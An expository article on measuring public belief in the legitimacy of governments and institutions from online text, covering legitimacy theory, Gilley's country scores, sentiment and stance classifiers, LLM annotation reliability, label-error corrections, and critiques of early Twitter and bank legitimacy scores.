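# Estimating public belief in the legitimacy of institutions from online text with machine learning

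## What a legitimacy belief is and how it reaches a text

Political legitimacy is the right of a government, court or other institution to rule or to make binding decisions. Political scientists have long studied how far the public believes in that right, mostly through surveys. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also tried to estimate this belief from online text, starting with scores computed from Twitter posts. They collect posts, comments or news articles, label each one with a machine-learning model (a program that has learned from examples how to sort texts), and combine the labels into a score for an institution or a country.

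Public belief in a state's legitimacy seems to affect how the state fares. In *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, the political scientist Bruce Gilley (2006) argued that states that lack legitimacy devote more resources to keeping power and fewer to governing, which reduces their support and makes them easier to overthrow.

### Legitimacy as a belief

The German sociologist Max Weber treated an order as legitimate to the extent that the people it rules believe it is. On this view, sociologists need not decide whether those people are right. A *legitimacy belief*, or perceived legitimacy, is a person's belief that an institution or ruler has the right to rule or make decisions. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the institution or ruler actually has that right, whatever people believe. A dictator might use propaganda to convince many people that he has the right to rule when he does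 not.

David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that belief alone does not make a ruler legitimate. If it did, a ruler could become legitimate just by persuading people, and researchers would have nothing to add about whether the persuasion had any basis. Beetham wanted researchers to check whether rulers gained power and use it according to the rules, whether moral beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules, and whether people show consent by what they do. Fossen (2013) describes a related complaint that Weber's followers cannot understand what is at stake when people dispute authority, because they set aside the question of justification. The complaint has some merit, since someone who writes that the president stole the election is making a true or false claim about whether the rules were followed.

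Still, a measure of belief is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a judgment of whether the institution has the right to rule, which no number of posts can settle. People do make this mistake. In *Beyond Black and White*, Gombert and Ruehle (2024) blame a vague line between the two senses of legitimacy for growing confusion in research on multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and other groups set rules together.

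### Specific and diffuse support

Suppose a citizen despises her government. It passes a law cutting pensions, and she hopes the constitutional court will strike it down, but the court upholds it. She is furious but complies because she thinks deciding such cases is the court's job. In political scientist David Easton's terms, she gives the government no *specific support*, meaning approval of current leaders, policies or results. She still gives the court *diffuse support*, an attachment to an institution that outlasts dislike of its current leaders or decisions. Diffuse support is broader than legitimacy belief because it can also come from habit or affection, but her belief that the court's job is to decide such cases is a legitimacy belief in the strict sense.

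Now suppose she calls the ruling a disgrace online. Anyone who counts angry posts about the court will wrongly list her among the people who reject the court.

Across countries, the legitimacy of the state and support for the government of the day are only moderately correlated. Gilley compared state legitimacy scores with two survey measures of government support and found correlations of 0.43 and 0.51, so each measure accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in legitimacy between countries. The distinction blurs where a ruling party has taken over the state, because citizens there have no separate state to approve of.

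Approval of the state reflects a belief in its legitimacy only when it is given for certain reasons. Gilley counts support for a regime as a view about legitimacy if a citizen gives it because the regime creates jobs for the country, but not if he gives it because he personally has a job. This distinction is hard to draw even with survey data. People's satisfaction with their own finances should have had little to do with the legitimacy scores, but the two correlated at 0.43, which Gilley called troubling. The distinction is harder to draw from short posts, which often give no reason for approval.

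### One's own view and what others seem to accept

Researchers who study organisations distinguish *propriety*, one person's own judgement that an institution is appropriate, from *validity*, the apparent consensus in a group that it is. Bitektine and Haack, in *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy*, also use the term *validity belief* for an individual's judgement of what the consensus is. "Appropriate" is a looser standard than "has the right to rule", but the distinction applies well enough to governments. In principle, a pollster can ask people for both their own judgement and their validity belief, which Haack and Sieweke (2020), in *Advancing the Measurement of Organizational Legitimacy, Reputation, and Status*, distinguish as first-order and second-order judgements, but online posts are not labelled as one or the other.

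Public text can reveal validity without revealing propriety, because people may keep their own judgements to themselves. Bitektine and Haack give the example of local hockey fans, among whom it is often bad form to criticise the home team, even one with repeated losses and scandals. They call the opinions that people withhold in such settings "silenced" judgements. Someone who read only the fans' public remarks would conclude that the whole town approved of the team. Under a repressive government, the penalty for a frank remark is worse than social disapproval, and some people go beyond silence to preference falsification, publicly expressing an opinion they do not hold.

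Haack, Schilke and Zucker (2020), in *Legitimacy Revisited*, add a third term, *consensus*, for the actual agreement between people's private judgements. Validity can persist after consensus has gone. In their account, sudden change may begin when people discover what others already think, without anyone having changed their mind. If that is right, a text score that mostly picks up validity could stay high until shortly before an institution loses its public standing, giving little warning of the loss.

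Public text also influences the beliefs it is supposed to record. Bitektine and Haack argue that each side's share of voice in the media determines what people take the consensus to be. *From Micro-Level to Macro-Level Legitimacy* (2022) proposes an influence in the other direction, from individual judgements on social media up to the collective judgement in the news. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) provides modest evidence from two survey experiments in Germany, with 663 and 1,203 participants. Participants read about an organisation that ran a public consultation or a COVID-19 testing and vaccination site, with varying information about whether authorities and ordinary people approved of it. Signs of approval led to more favourable judgements than signs of disapproval. Approval from ordinary people mattered more than approval from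 authorities, although official criticism outweighed strong popular support. The best predictor of judgements was whether participants thought that this type of organisation, public or private, belonged in the job. Beliefs about a regime are presumably harder to change than beliefs about a vaccination site, but someone who floods a platform with praise may still change some minds as well as distort estimates of public belief.

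### What surveys ask, and Gilley's country scores

Most standard survey questions don't mention a right to rule. The World Values Survey covers many countries in waves several years apart. Its interviewers name an organisation and ask how much confidence the respondent has in it, from "a great deal" to "none at all". Eurobarometer interviewers ask whether people "tend to trust" the European Union, and Afrobarometer interviewers ask how much the African Union helps the respondent's country. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, a study of opinion about international organisations, uses all three as evidence of legitimacy beliefs and describes this as a pragmatic choice forced by scattered data.

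These questions are proxies, and some are better than others. Helpfulness looks much closer to specific support than to a belief about rights. Trust is a better proxy, but Levi (2019) holds that trustworthiness is at best a necessary condition for legitimating beliefs, not a sufficient one. I might trust a foreign army to hand out food fairly and still deny that it has the right to govern my town.

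Gilley tried to overcome this by adding behaviour. He defines a state as more legitimate the more it is "treated by its citizens as rightfully holding and exercising political power", and how people treat a state includes what they do. He recast Beetham's three tests as citizens' views and actions, and found nine indicators for 72 countries, with data from the late 1990s and early 2000s.

| Component | Weight | Survey answers | Behaviour |
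|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | 25% | State's respect for human rights; confidence in the police; confidence in the civil service | None |
| Justification | 50% | Satisfaction with democratic development; rating of the political system; satisfaction with how democracy works | Share of civil protests that involve violence |
| Consent | 25% | None | Voter turnout; share of central revenue from taxes on income, profits, capital gains and property |

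The measure includes these taxes because people can evade them more easily than sales or export taxes, so a state that relies on them needs some cooperation from its citizens. Each component is scored from 0 to 10, and the final score is 0.25 × legality + 0.50 × justification + 0.25 × consent. Protest violence makes up half of the justification component, so behaviour supplies half of the total score.

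Adding behaviour changes some countries' scores a great deal. Egypt scored 8.64 on the six survey questions alone, the highest of all 72 countries, but its full score was 5.01, in 40th place. China fell from 8.50 to 6.58, while Argentina rose from 1.98 to 4.03, though part of that gain may only reflect Argentina's compulsory voting. Egyptians may have given interviewers safe answers, and Gilley warns that fear and repression can distort scores under authoritarian rule. But turnout and tax revenue also depend on many things besides legitimacy, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation accounts for Egypt's gap.

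A deeper dispute is whether survey answers and behaviour belong in the same measure of legitimacy. If both were effects of one hidden belief, they should correlate, but in Gilley's data they mostly do not. Turnout correlates with the two groups of survey questions at 0.08 and −0.01, and protest violence at −0.04 and −0.03. Gilley argues that they are components of legitimacy rather than effects of it, much as income and education are components of social status, and that components need not correlate. Mitchell Seligson and John Booth, by contrast, accepted as legitimacy only what correlates with certain observed behaviours. Gilley (2012) reported in *State Legitimacy* that their scores for eight Latin American countries correlated at just 0.55 with a replication of his method.

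Treating the indicators as ingredients of legitimacy is coherent, but it makes the score's validity depend entirely on the definition. Gilley's external check is also weaker than it looks. He cited a correlation of 0.64 with political stability as evidence that the score is valid, but he had chosen the weights partly because they brought the score closer to a World Bank Institute measure of political stability.

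The Egyptian case is the most relevant to scoring text because posts, like survey answers, are expressed attitudes. If a score based only on posts is too high, it includes no turnout or tax data that would lower it.

### From a belief to a number

A belief has to get through six steps before it counts towards a published score, and an error can enter at each.

1. **A person holds a belief.** The person may have no view about anyone's right to rule, in which case the post records something else, such as annoyance at a parking fine.
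2. **The person chooses to speak.** People who post differ from people who do not, and fear makes some keep quiet and others profess a loyalty they do not feel.
3. **The post survives.** Censors, platform moderators and nervous authors delete posts, and they do not pick them at random.
4. **An analyst collects it.** A keyword search misses posts that use a nickname for the ruler, and it sweeps in machine-written posts and the output of coordinated accounts, which someone runs together to make an opinion look more common than it is.
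5. **A model or a human reader classifies it.** Either can mistake anger at a decision for a denial of the right to decide, or take sarcasm for praise.
6. **The analyst counts it.** One person who posts a hundred times can outweigh ninety-nine people who post once, and the total describes posts rather than the target population, the people whose beliefs the analyst wanted to know.

Collecting more posts reduces only random errors, which tend to average out. Many of the errors above push the estimate in one direction. If most critics stay silent and censors delete the posts of the few who speak, a sample of ten million posts will be biased in the same way as a sample of ten thousand, though it will look more precise.

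### Why anyone would replace a survey

Survey results can also misrepresent what the public believes, because some people refuse to answer and others lie. But a pollster chooses whom to approach and asks everyone the same question, and an analyst of online posts can do neither. The case for using text therefore has to rest on what surveys cannot provide.

One reason to use online text is cost. A national survey needs a fresh sample and a round of interviews each time, whereas an analyst who has built a system for classifying posts can run it again for little money. Speed may matter more. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* reports that average confidence in the United Nations fell from about 58 percent in 1994 to about 46 percent in 2014 and was 48 percent afterwards, but these figures come from five survey waves over a quarter of a century, and the set of countries changes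 from wave to wave. A court ruling or a disputed election can change minds within a week, and there are posts from that week but usually no survey.

Response rates have also fallen in many countries, so pollsters work harder to reach fewer people and rely more on statistical adjustment to account for those who refuse. Surveys therefore have less of an advantage over online text, but they still have some, because pollsters at least know how many people declined.

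Text looks most attractive in places where nobody can run a survey, or where nobody can safely ask whether the ruler has a right to rule, since people there may still be writing. That may be a real advantage in a war zone. The argument is much weaker where the government is the obstacle, because a state that keeps pollsters out can usually read the posts too, and the people writing them know that it can.

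## Recognising a legitimacy judgement in a sentence

Before a post can count towards a published score, a person or a model has to determine whether its author has a view on an institution's right to rule or decide. A statement that affirms or denies that right is a *legitimacy judgement*. Few people write anything as direct as "I accept this court's authority", and analysts have often settled for software that measures how cheerful or angry a text is.

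### Four posts about one court

Go back to the constitutional court that upheld the pension cut. Here are four invented posts about its ruling.

| Post | Sentiment | Stance on the ruling | Approval of the court's work | Legitimacy judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This ruling is a disgrace and I'm livid. But it was theirs to make, so we live with it." | Negative | Against | No | Affirms |
| "Wonderful news, the budget is safe! Funny that nobody ever gave judges the right to decide budgets." | Positive | For | Yes | Denies |
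| "Slow, overpaid and wrong again. Worst court in Europe." | Negative | Against | No | None |
| "Parliament's term had run out when it appointed three of these judges. Their rulings bind nobody." | Neutral | Not stated | Not stated | Denies |

*Sentiment* is how positive or negative the wording of a text is, and it gives the wrong answer about legitimacy for all four posts. Those posts are contrived, and in real data people who deny a court's authority are probably angrier than average, so sentiment will carry some signal. But it will also drop when people are only angry about their pensions, and an analyst looking at the overall score can't tell this apart from a loss of legitimacy.

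*Stance* is whether the author is for or against a named object, whatever the tone. Bestvater and Monroe argue in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that sentiment scores capture a document's overall tone, whereas political analysts often want its stance towards a particular target. They used separate hand-made labels for tone and stance in tweets about the Women's March and the confirmation hearings of the US judge Brett Kavanaugh. A tweet about the hearings can be furious because its author supports Kavanaugh.

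Stance is closer to legitimacy, but how close depends on the target. If the target is "the court", a stance model will group a writer who thinks the judges are slow and overpaid with one who thinks their rulings bind nobody. Stance and legitimacy judgement coincide only if the target is "the court's right to decide this case". Approval doesn't establish belief in legitimacy either. The writer who celebrates the safe budget expresses strong specific support for the court but denies that judges may decide budgets at all.

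### Object, verdict and standard

Researchers who label such judgements by hand work from a *codebook*, a set of written rules. A coder can record the object of the judgement, the verdict, and the standard behind it, such as legality, fairness or results. In the post about parliament's expired term, the object is the court, the verdict is negative and the standard is legality. If a coder can't name a standard, the author may just be venting.

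Schmidtke (2018), in *Elite Legitimation and Delegitimation of International Organizations in the Media*, applied this kind of scheme to the press. Six coders read quality newspapers from Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, published in the days around major summits from 1998 to 2013. They counted a statement only if it judged an organisation as a whole against some shared norm, and found 6,658 such judgements of the European Union, the United Nations and the G8, a group of large economies.

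In one borderline case, the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke argued that a strong UN was in America's national interest. The coders did not count this as a legitimacy judgement because they saw it as a cost-benefit calculation, but they would have counted an appeal to the global interest. Gilley draws a similar line between public and personal reasons for supporting a regime.

People can apply a rule this fine-grained, but it takes a lot of work. The team ran a broad keyword search to miss few relevant articles, then removed the irrelevant ones by hand. On a test sample of about a tenth of the material, pairs of coders agreed at least 90 percent of the time. For the full set, a second coder checked every judgement and two more colleagues settled disputes. In 2018, Schmidtke saw no automated procedure that could do this reliably.

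Most of the judgements were critical. In an average country and year, 27 percent were positive, ranging from 22 percent for the G8 to 35 percent for the UN. About half of the judgements came from journalists, so the figures describe elite debate and are weak evidence of what newspaper readers believed.

Cupać and Heidenreich (2025), in *A house divided*, used software to identify the object and the verdict, and human readers to identify the standard. They collected nearly 24,000 documents from the websites of eleven feminist or feminist-informed NGOs and ten conservative ones, all active at the UN. They found mentions of the UN using a word list of UN bodies and documents. They then used *semantic role labelling*, which identifies who does what to whom in a sentence, to pick out the sentences where the UN acts or someone acts on it. Another program scored each sentence by how close its words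 were in meaning to a few chosen positive and negative words. Finally, they read 60 documents from the high and low points of the resulting curves.

Feminist groups wrote more positively about the UN than conservative groups did throughout. Their scores dipped in 2015, when they complained about missed development targets and their exclusion from negotiations on women's rights. Conservative groups' scores hit a low in 2017, when they accused UN agencies of promoting abortion without a legal mandate.

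An NGO that accuses an agency of acting without a mandate denies its right to act, while one that complains about missed targets is unhappy with its results. Both complaints lower the score in the same way, and only the hand reading separates them. Cupać and Heidenreich acknowledge that sentiment is a proxy. They checked the program's scores against hand-coded sentiment and found correlations of 0.77 and 0.81, which shows that the program measures tone. They also treat recognition of the UN's authority separately and define legitimacy as the belief that the UN uses that authority appropriately, which is closer to approval than to belief in its right to act.

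### Word lists and trained classifiers

*Stay Tuned*, an article on measuring stance, sorts the available tools into three families. Word-list methods add up preset values for individual words. Supervised models start with general training on language, and researchers then *fine-tune* them, or train them further on labelled examples of the task. Generative large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on very large amounts of text, can label a post from a written description of the task.

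A sentiment word list gives "disgrace" and "livid" negative values, so it classes the livid author as hostile. A list of legitimacy words, such as "usurper" and "unconstitutional", would catch some denials of legitimacy. But it would also wrongly flag "nobody can call this court unconstitutional" and miss "their rulings bind nobody", which contains none of the listed words.

Fine-tuned models do better because they use the whole sentence. Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025) built the closest thing to a legitimacy classifier in *The Enemy from Within*, a study of how Israeli politicians delegitimise each other. They labelled 10,410 Hebrew sentences, with 6,690 from politicians' and parties' Facebook posts, 2,504 from speeches in the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and 1,216 from news sites. They classed 1,812 of them (17.4 percent) as delegitimising.

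Their codebook covers attacks on politicians, political groups and institutions for who they are, with no argument about policy. Typical signs are a denial of the target's right to take part in politics, a claim that the target endangers the state, expressions of disgust, or a comparison with Nazis or terrorists. A call to investigate a politician for betraying the state counts, but a sentence that condemns a budget as negligent and dangerous to society does not. On a test sample of 170 sentences, three annotators reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

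Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan argue that delegitimisation differs from rudeness, and their labels support this. Only about a quarter of the 642 delegitimising sentences they examined more closely contained mockery, insults or swearing, so a filter for incivility would miss most of the rest.

They fine-tuned nine models on 70 percent of the sentences and tested them on 15 percent that they had held back. The best was DictaLM 2.0, a model specialised in Hebrew. Imagine that it reads 1,000 sentences with the same mix as the labelled set, so that 174 are delegitimising. It flags about 164 sentences, and 124 of those flags are correct. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 0.756. *Recall* is the share of delegitimising sentences that the model finds, here 0.714. The F1 score combines the two:

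F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.735

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A program that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.174, for an F1 of 0.30. Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.31 even after fine-tuning. Plain accuracy gives higher scores but is less useful. DictaLM labelled 90.5 percent of the sentences correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get about 83 percent.

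Across the full archives, the model flagged about 7 percent of sentences both on Facebook and in the Knesset in 2018–2021. In Knesset speeches, the average share rose from 6.6 percent before 2019 to 9.8 percent in 2019–2023. On Facebook, the share spiked around elections.

An F1 of 0.74 is respectable for a distinction this subtle, but the classifier is still some way from measuring public belief. Its texts came from politicians and the press. It detects denials of legitimacy but not affirmations, so it would miss our livid author's acceptance of the ruling. Its definition of delegitimising includes contemptuous nicknames, which makes it broader than denying a right to rule. Institutions were the target in only about a quarter of the closely examined sentences, and DictaLM's F1 for recognising an institutional target was 0.53. Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan add that the labels cover single sentences,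 so the classifier may miss irony, metaphor and attacks that build up over several sentences.

### Prompted language models

A researcher using an LLM doesn't have to label thousands of sentences first. They put the codebook and the post into a *prompt*, the written instruction to the model, and the model returns a label. Fine-tuning can still improve a small model a great deal. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for labelling the political leaning of news articles rose from 0.50 with prompting alone to 0.72 after fine-tuning.

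Larger and newer models now roughly match careful human annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per concept. The three researchers labelled the texts without discussing hard cases, and gave the same codebooks to 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the seven easier concepts, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven harder concepts, the researchers agreed with each other at only 0.28, and those same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

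The models also disagreed most with each other on the texts that divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the text or the codebook. When they rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. This is good evidence, though they acknowledge that trained coders would have set a higher standard. Legitimacy was not among the 14 concepts, and it seems more likely to resemble the harder ones.

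Human coders fill gaps in a codebook's written rules through training and discussion, but an LLM depends much more directly on the text of the rules (*When F1 Is Not Enough*, 2026). For example, a research assistant who has been taught about diffuse support will know to record no legitimacy judgement for "Worst court in Europe", but a model that has to choose between "legitimate" and "illegitimate" will presumably choose "illegitimate". More generally, if a text doesn't mention the attribute in question, the model must either abstain or make an unwarranted inference (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026). The codebook therefore needs a "no judgement" label and examples of when to use it.

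Even with a good codebook, the analyst must choose a model and word the prompt, and different choices give different labels. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that even identical prompts can produce different labels at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices affect researchers' conclusions. They ran 18 models, each with several prompts, on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, on a measure that gives false alarms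 the same weight as missed or reversed differences.

On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time despite a high F1 of 0.93. Careful prompt design did little to prevent such errors. By trying several models and prompts and keeping the most convenient result, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. A ministry that wants its courts to look legitimate could do the same and publish only the most favourable result. Choosing the models and prompts in advance, and reporting the results from all of them, would make this harder.

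These findings don't contradict those of Nakamura and colleagues, despite appearances. Two careful humans who agree only moderately would also reach different conclusions from the same texts. Part of the 31 percent comes from results near the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, are also now old. Their figures on size are harder to dismiss, because a legitimacy score is an estimate of size. Even where a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by 40 percent or more on average.

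Consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. On a fact-checking task, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that a model gave the same wrong answer however the researchers worded the prompt. Repeatable labels can also fail to match surveys.

### What label errors do to a total

Suppose an analyst wants the share of posts that deny a court's authority, and call the true share *p*. The classifier flags some of these posts correctly (the true-positive rate, which is the same thing as recall) and flags some of the other posts by mistake (the false-positive rate). The share of posts that it flags is then:

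observed share = *p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

Suppose 10 percent of posts deny an institution's legitimacy, and a classifier flags 75 percent of those posts and 8 percent of the rest. Correct flags make up 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent of all posts, and wrong flags make up 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2 percent. The classifier therefore flags 14.7 percent of posts, nearly one and a half times the true share, and almost half of its flags are wrong. Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags here because posts that don't deny legitimacy are nine times as common as posts that do.

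Real changes also look smaller than they are. If the true share rises from 10 to 20 percent, the observed share rises by only 6.7 points, from 14.7 to 21.4 percent.

An analyst who knows both error rates can undo the damage by solving for *p*:

*p* = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.147 − 0.08) / (0.75 − 0.08) = 0.10, which is correct. But the correction is sensitive to the error rates, which someone has to estimate by checking a sample by hand. A random sample of 500 posts would contain about 450 that don't deny the court's authority, which is enough to estimate the false-positive rate only to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. With that uncertainty alone, the estimate of *p* ranges from 6.5 to 13 percent.

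The Hebrew classifier's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5 percent on the labelled sentences. If its error rates were the same in the Knesset archive for 2018–2021, an observed share of 7 percent delegitimising sentences would mean a true share of about 3 percent. However, the share of delegitimising sentences in the labelled set was more than twice the share the model flagged in the archive, so the labelled set may also have had a higher proportion of borderline cases. If the false-positive rate in the archive were 2 percent, the true share would be about 7 percent. The upward trend remains under either assumption, provided the error rates stayed constant over three decades of changing political language.

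Some texts have no correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all of these ambiguous texts first as a no and then as a yes, and reporting the range between the two results. If 90 posts in 1,000 clearly deny a court's authority and 60 more might, the share that deny it lies between 9 and 15 percent.

The correction gives wrong figures for individual groups when their error rates differ. Suppose the true share is 10 percent in both the north and the south, but northerners swear affectionately more often. The classifier therefore wrongly flags 14 percent of harmless posts in the north and 4 percent in the south. If two-fifths of the posts come from the north, the average false-positive rate is 8 percent, as before, and the corrected national figure is right. But correcting each region with that average gives 18 percent for the north and under 5 percent for the south.

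Some models do make uneven errors of this sort. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), the small model DeepSeek R1 8B, choosing among three labels, scored an F1 of 0.92 on texts about politicians and 0.80 on the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B showed almost no gap, so an analyst has to check each model separately. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that the errors of some models on some tasks harmed group comparisons more than the same number of random errors would have.

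Error rates can also drift over time. If the court's critics start using irony and the true-positive rate falls from 75 to 45 percent, the observed share drops to 11.7 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. Correcting that share with last year's error rates gives 5.5 percent, so the court seems to have won over nearly half its opponents. The analyst's model can also cause drift, because companies may change their models without notice, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns.

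The remedy is to check a fresh random sample by hand for every group and period the analyst wants to compare. This works, but it loses some of the speed and low cost that made text attractive. The checkers also have to understand jokes and coded language. Under censorship, critics have a strong incentive to keep inventing coded language that neither the classifier nor an outside reader will recognise.

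## Turning many texts into one legitimacy score

After a person or a model labels the posts, the analyst has to combine the labels into one score. Most posts about an institution do not judge its right to rule. The analyst can drop these posts, count them as acceptance, or score them for something else, such as tone. This choice can determine whether the final score is positive or negative.

### The first score from tweets

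Liu and Lee believed their 2014 paper, *Quantifying Political Legitimacy from Twitter*, was the first attempt to compute political legitimacy from a large body of social media posts. Lee did part of the work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and one of the uses they had in mind for the result was as input to a computer simulation.

They had no definition of legitimacy that a computer could apply, so they assumed that it had something to do with topics such as elections, war, justice and human rights. To get a list of words for each topic, they ran *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, on political science articles. They then scored each tweet in three steps:

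1. Look up the tweet's words in each topic's list and add up the importance of the matches. One measure of a word's importance is *f* / √(1 + *f*²), where *f* is its frequency.
2. Multiply each topic's total by a weight. This gives a vector, a row of numbers with one entry per topic.
3. Multiply the length of the vector by the tweet's sentiment *s*, which runs from −1 to 1.

L-score = *s* × √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₖ²)

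Suppose there are four topics, and a mildly negative tweet has the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) and a sentiment of −0.5. The vector's length is √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.67, so the tweet scores about −0.34. Liu and Lee averaged these scores for each day, standardised and smoothed the daily averages, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 10, like Gilley's country scores.

The formula contains nothing about a right to rule. The "election" list includes "party", "house", "time" and "new", so a positive tweet about having a good time at a party in a new house would count in favour of the state's legitimacy.

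If *f* is a simple count, the importance formula gives a value of 0.71 to a word that occurs once and 0.995 to a word that occurs ten times. Almost all listed words therefore count about equally, and the length of the vector mostly reflects how many of them the tweet contains. Longer tweets will tend to have more extreme scores, whether their sentiment is positive or negative.

Text length has misled researchers before. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) revisits its author's earlier finding that language models narrowed conservative speech on Reddit more than progressive speech. The effect disappeared when the author reanalysed six million comments with a measure that did not track their length.

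### One correlation out of sixteen

To test the score, Liu and Lee collected 300,450 English-language tweets over 40 days in autumn 2013, covering Brazil, China, Iran, Japan, Norway, Spain, Turkey and the United States. Just under half came from inside a box drawn on the map around one of these countries. The rest mentioned one of them, for example with the hashtag "#USA", and could come from anywhere.

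For each set of tweets, they tried four numbers of topics and two kinds of sentiment, one graded between −1 and 1 and the other allowing only those two extremes. That made sixteen versions of the score. They correlated each version with the scores that Gilley had published in 2012:

| Topics | Tweets from the country, graded sentiment | Tweets from the country, extreme sentiment | Tweets about the country, graded sentiment | Tweets about the country, extreme sentiment |
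|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.38 | −0.59 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.31 | −0.63 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Liu and Lee singled out the correlation of 0.80 as significant, with a p-value of 0.017. If the score were unrelated to legitimacy, a single test on eight countries would produce a correlation this far from zero only 1.7 percent of the time. But they ran sixteen tests. If those tests were independent, an unrelated score would have about a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level, and about a 24 percent chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower. The tests were not independent, since they shared tweets and a benchmark, so the real chance of a result like theirs is probably lower than 24 percent, though still well above 1.7 percent.

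The other fifteen results are also discouraging. The second-best correlation is 0.47, well short of the roughly 0.71 needed for significance with eight countries, and the average of all sixteen is 0.08. With four topics and the same tweets, changing only the type of sentiment moved the correlation from 0.80 to −0.45. Liu and Lee wrote that the extreme values made little difference to the scores, but in the tweets from inside the countries, those values reversed the sign of the correlation for every number of topics. An analyst who tried only that version would have concluded that happier tweets come from less legitimate states.

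Even if this had been the only test, eight countries would provide little evidence. The 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.22 to 0.96. The test also compares different countries rather than tracking changes within one, so it can't show whether the score would change when a government loses legitimacy from one month to the next. Detecting such changes would be the score's main advantage over a survey. Liu and Lee acknowledged that they needed more countries and more tweets, and that nobody had established how accurate the benchmark was. A fairer test would be to choose the best version of the score using one set of countries and then test it once on a different set.

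The choice of English also makes the samples less representative. Most Brazilians post in Portuguese. China and Iran had blocked Twitter in 2009, so users there generally needed software to get around the block. People who tweeted in English from these countries were presumably more likely than other residents to be foreigners, students, businesspeople or activists writing for readers abroad. Their tweets may show how such people present the country to outsiders, but they can't represent the views of its public. In the United States, English is the ordinary language of political argument, so any difference between the American and Chinese scores mixes a difference in legitimacy with a difference in who writes in English. The Chinese sample was also small. Filtering left 7,569 tweets from inside the box, or fewer than 200 a day.

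The forty-day period was also short, and a shutdown of the US federal government took up more than two weeks of it. An angry tweet about the shutdown may have expressed only low specific support for Congress.

### What to do with neutral texts

In *Measuring Organizational Legitimacy in Social Media* (2018), Etter, Colleoni and colleagues used trained classifiers instead of topic lists to study a large Italian bank they call ItalyBank. Legitimacy here means that society accepts the bank and what it does, not that the bank has a right to rule. The researchers argue that ordinary people grant or deny this acceptance through emotional reactions, which would make sentiment a reasonable thing to measure.

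They collected a year of Italian tweets that named the bank, kept only those with a hashtag, and removed the bank's own. That left 14,179 tweets by 5,991 authors. Three people labelled 1,459 tweets as positive, neutral or negative towards the bank, and a classifier trained on those labels reached an accuracy of about 80 percent. For each month, the team then calculated the *Janis-Fadner coefficient*, an older measure from research on news coverage. In its usual form, with *e* favourable texts, *c* critical texts and *t* texts in total, it is:

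(*e*² − *ec*) / *t*² if favourable texts outnumber critical ones

(*ec* − *c*²) / *t*² if critical texts outnumber favourable ones

The result runs from −1, if every text is critical, to +1, if every text is favourable. The bank averaged −0.29 on Twitter but +0.49 in 722 articles from two national newspapers. Etter and colleagues concluded that citizens judged the bank more harshly than the press did.

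Much of that gap could come from the treatment of neutral texts. About two-thirds of the tweets were neutral. The newspaper coding had no neutral category, and coders counted an article as an endorsement unless it questioned the bank. A report on the bank's quarterly results therefore counted as neutral in a tweet but favourable in a newspaper.

If neutral tweets were counted as endorsements, as in the newspaper rule, the Twitter coefficient would rise from −0.29 to roughly +0.40, not far below the newspapers' score. This estimate assumes that the original coefficient left out neutral tweets, in which case −0.29 means about 71 critical tweets for every 29 favourable ones. Only 34 percent of tweets had any tone, so about 24 percent of all tweets were critical, and the other 76 percent would count as endorsements.

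Even the critical tweets may not have been about this bank's legitimacy. Some appeared under hashtags such as "#badbank", and Etter and colleagues suggest that people were still blaming the bank for a financial crisis that had only partly affected it. The survey they used for comparison gave the bank 56.5 points out of 100 in one year and 57.5 in the next, but two annual scores can't confirm or refute twelve monthly ones.

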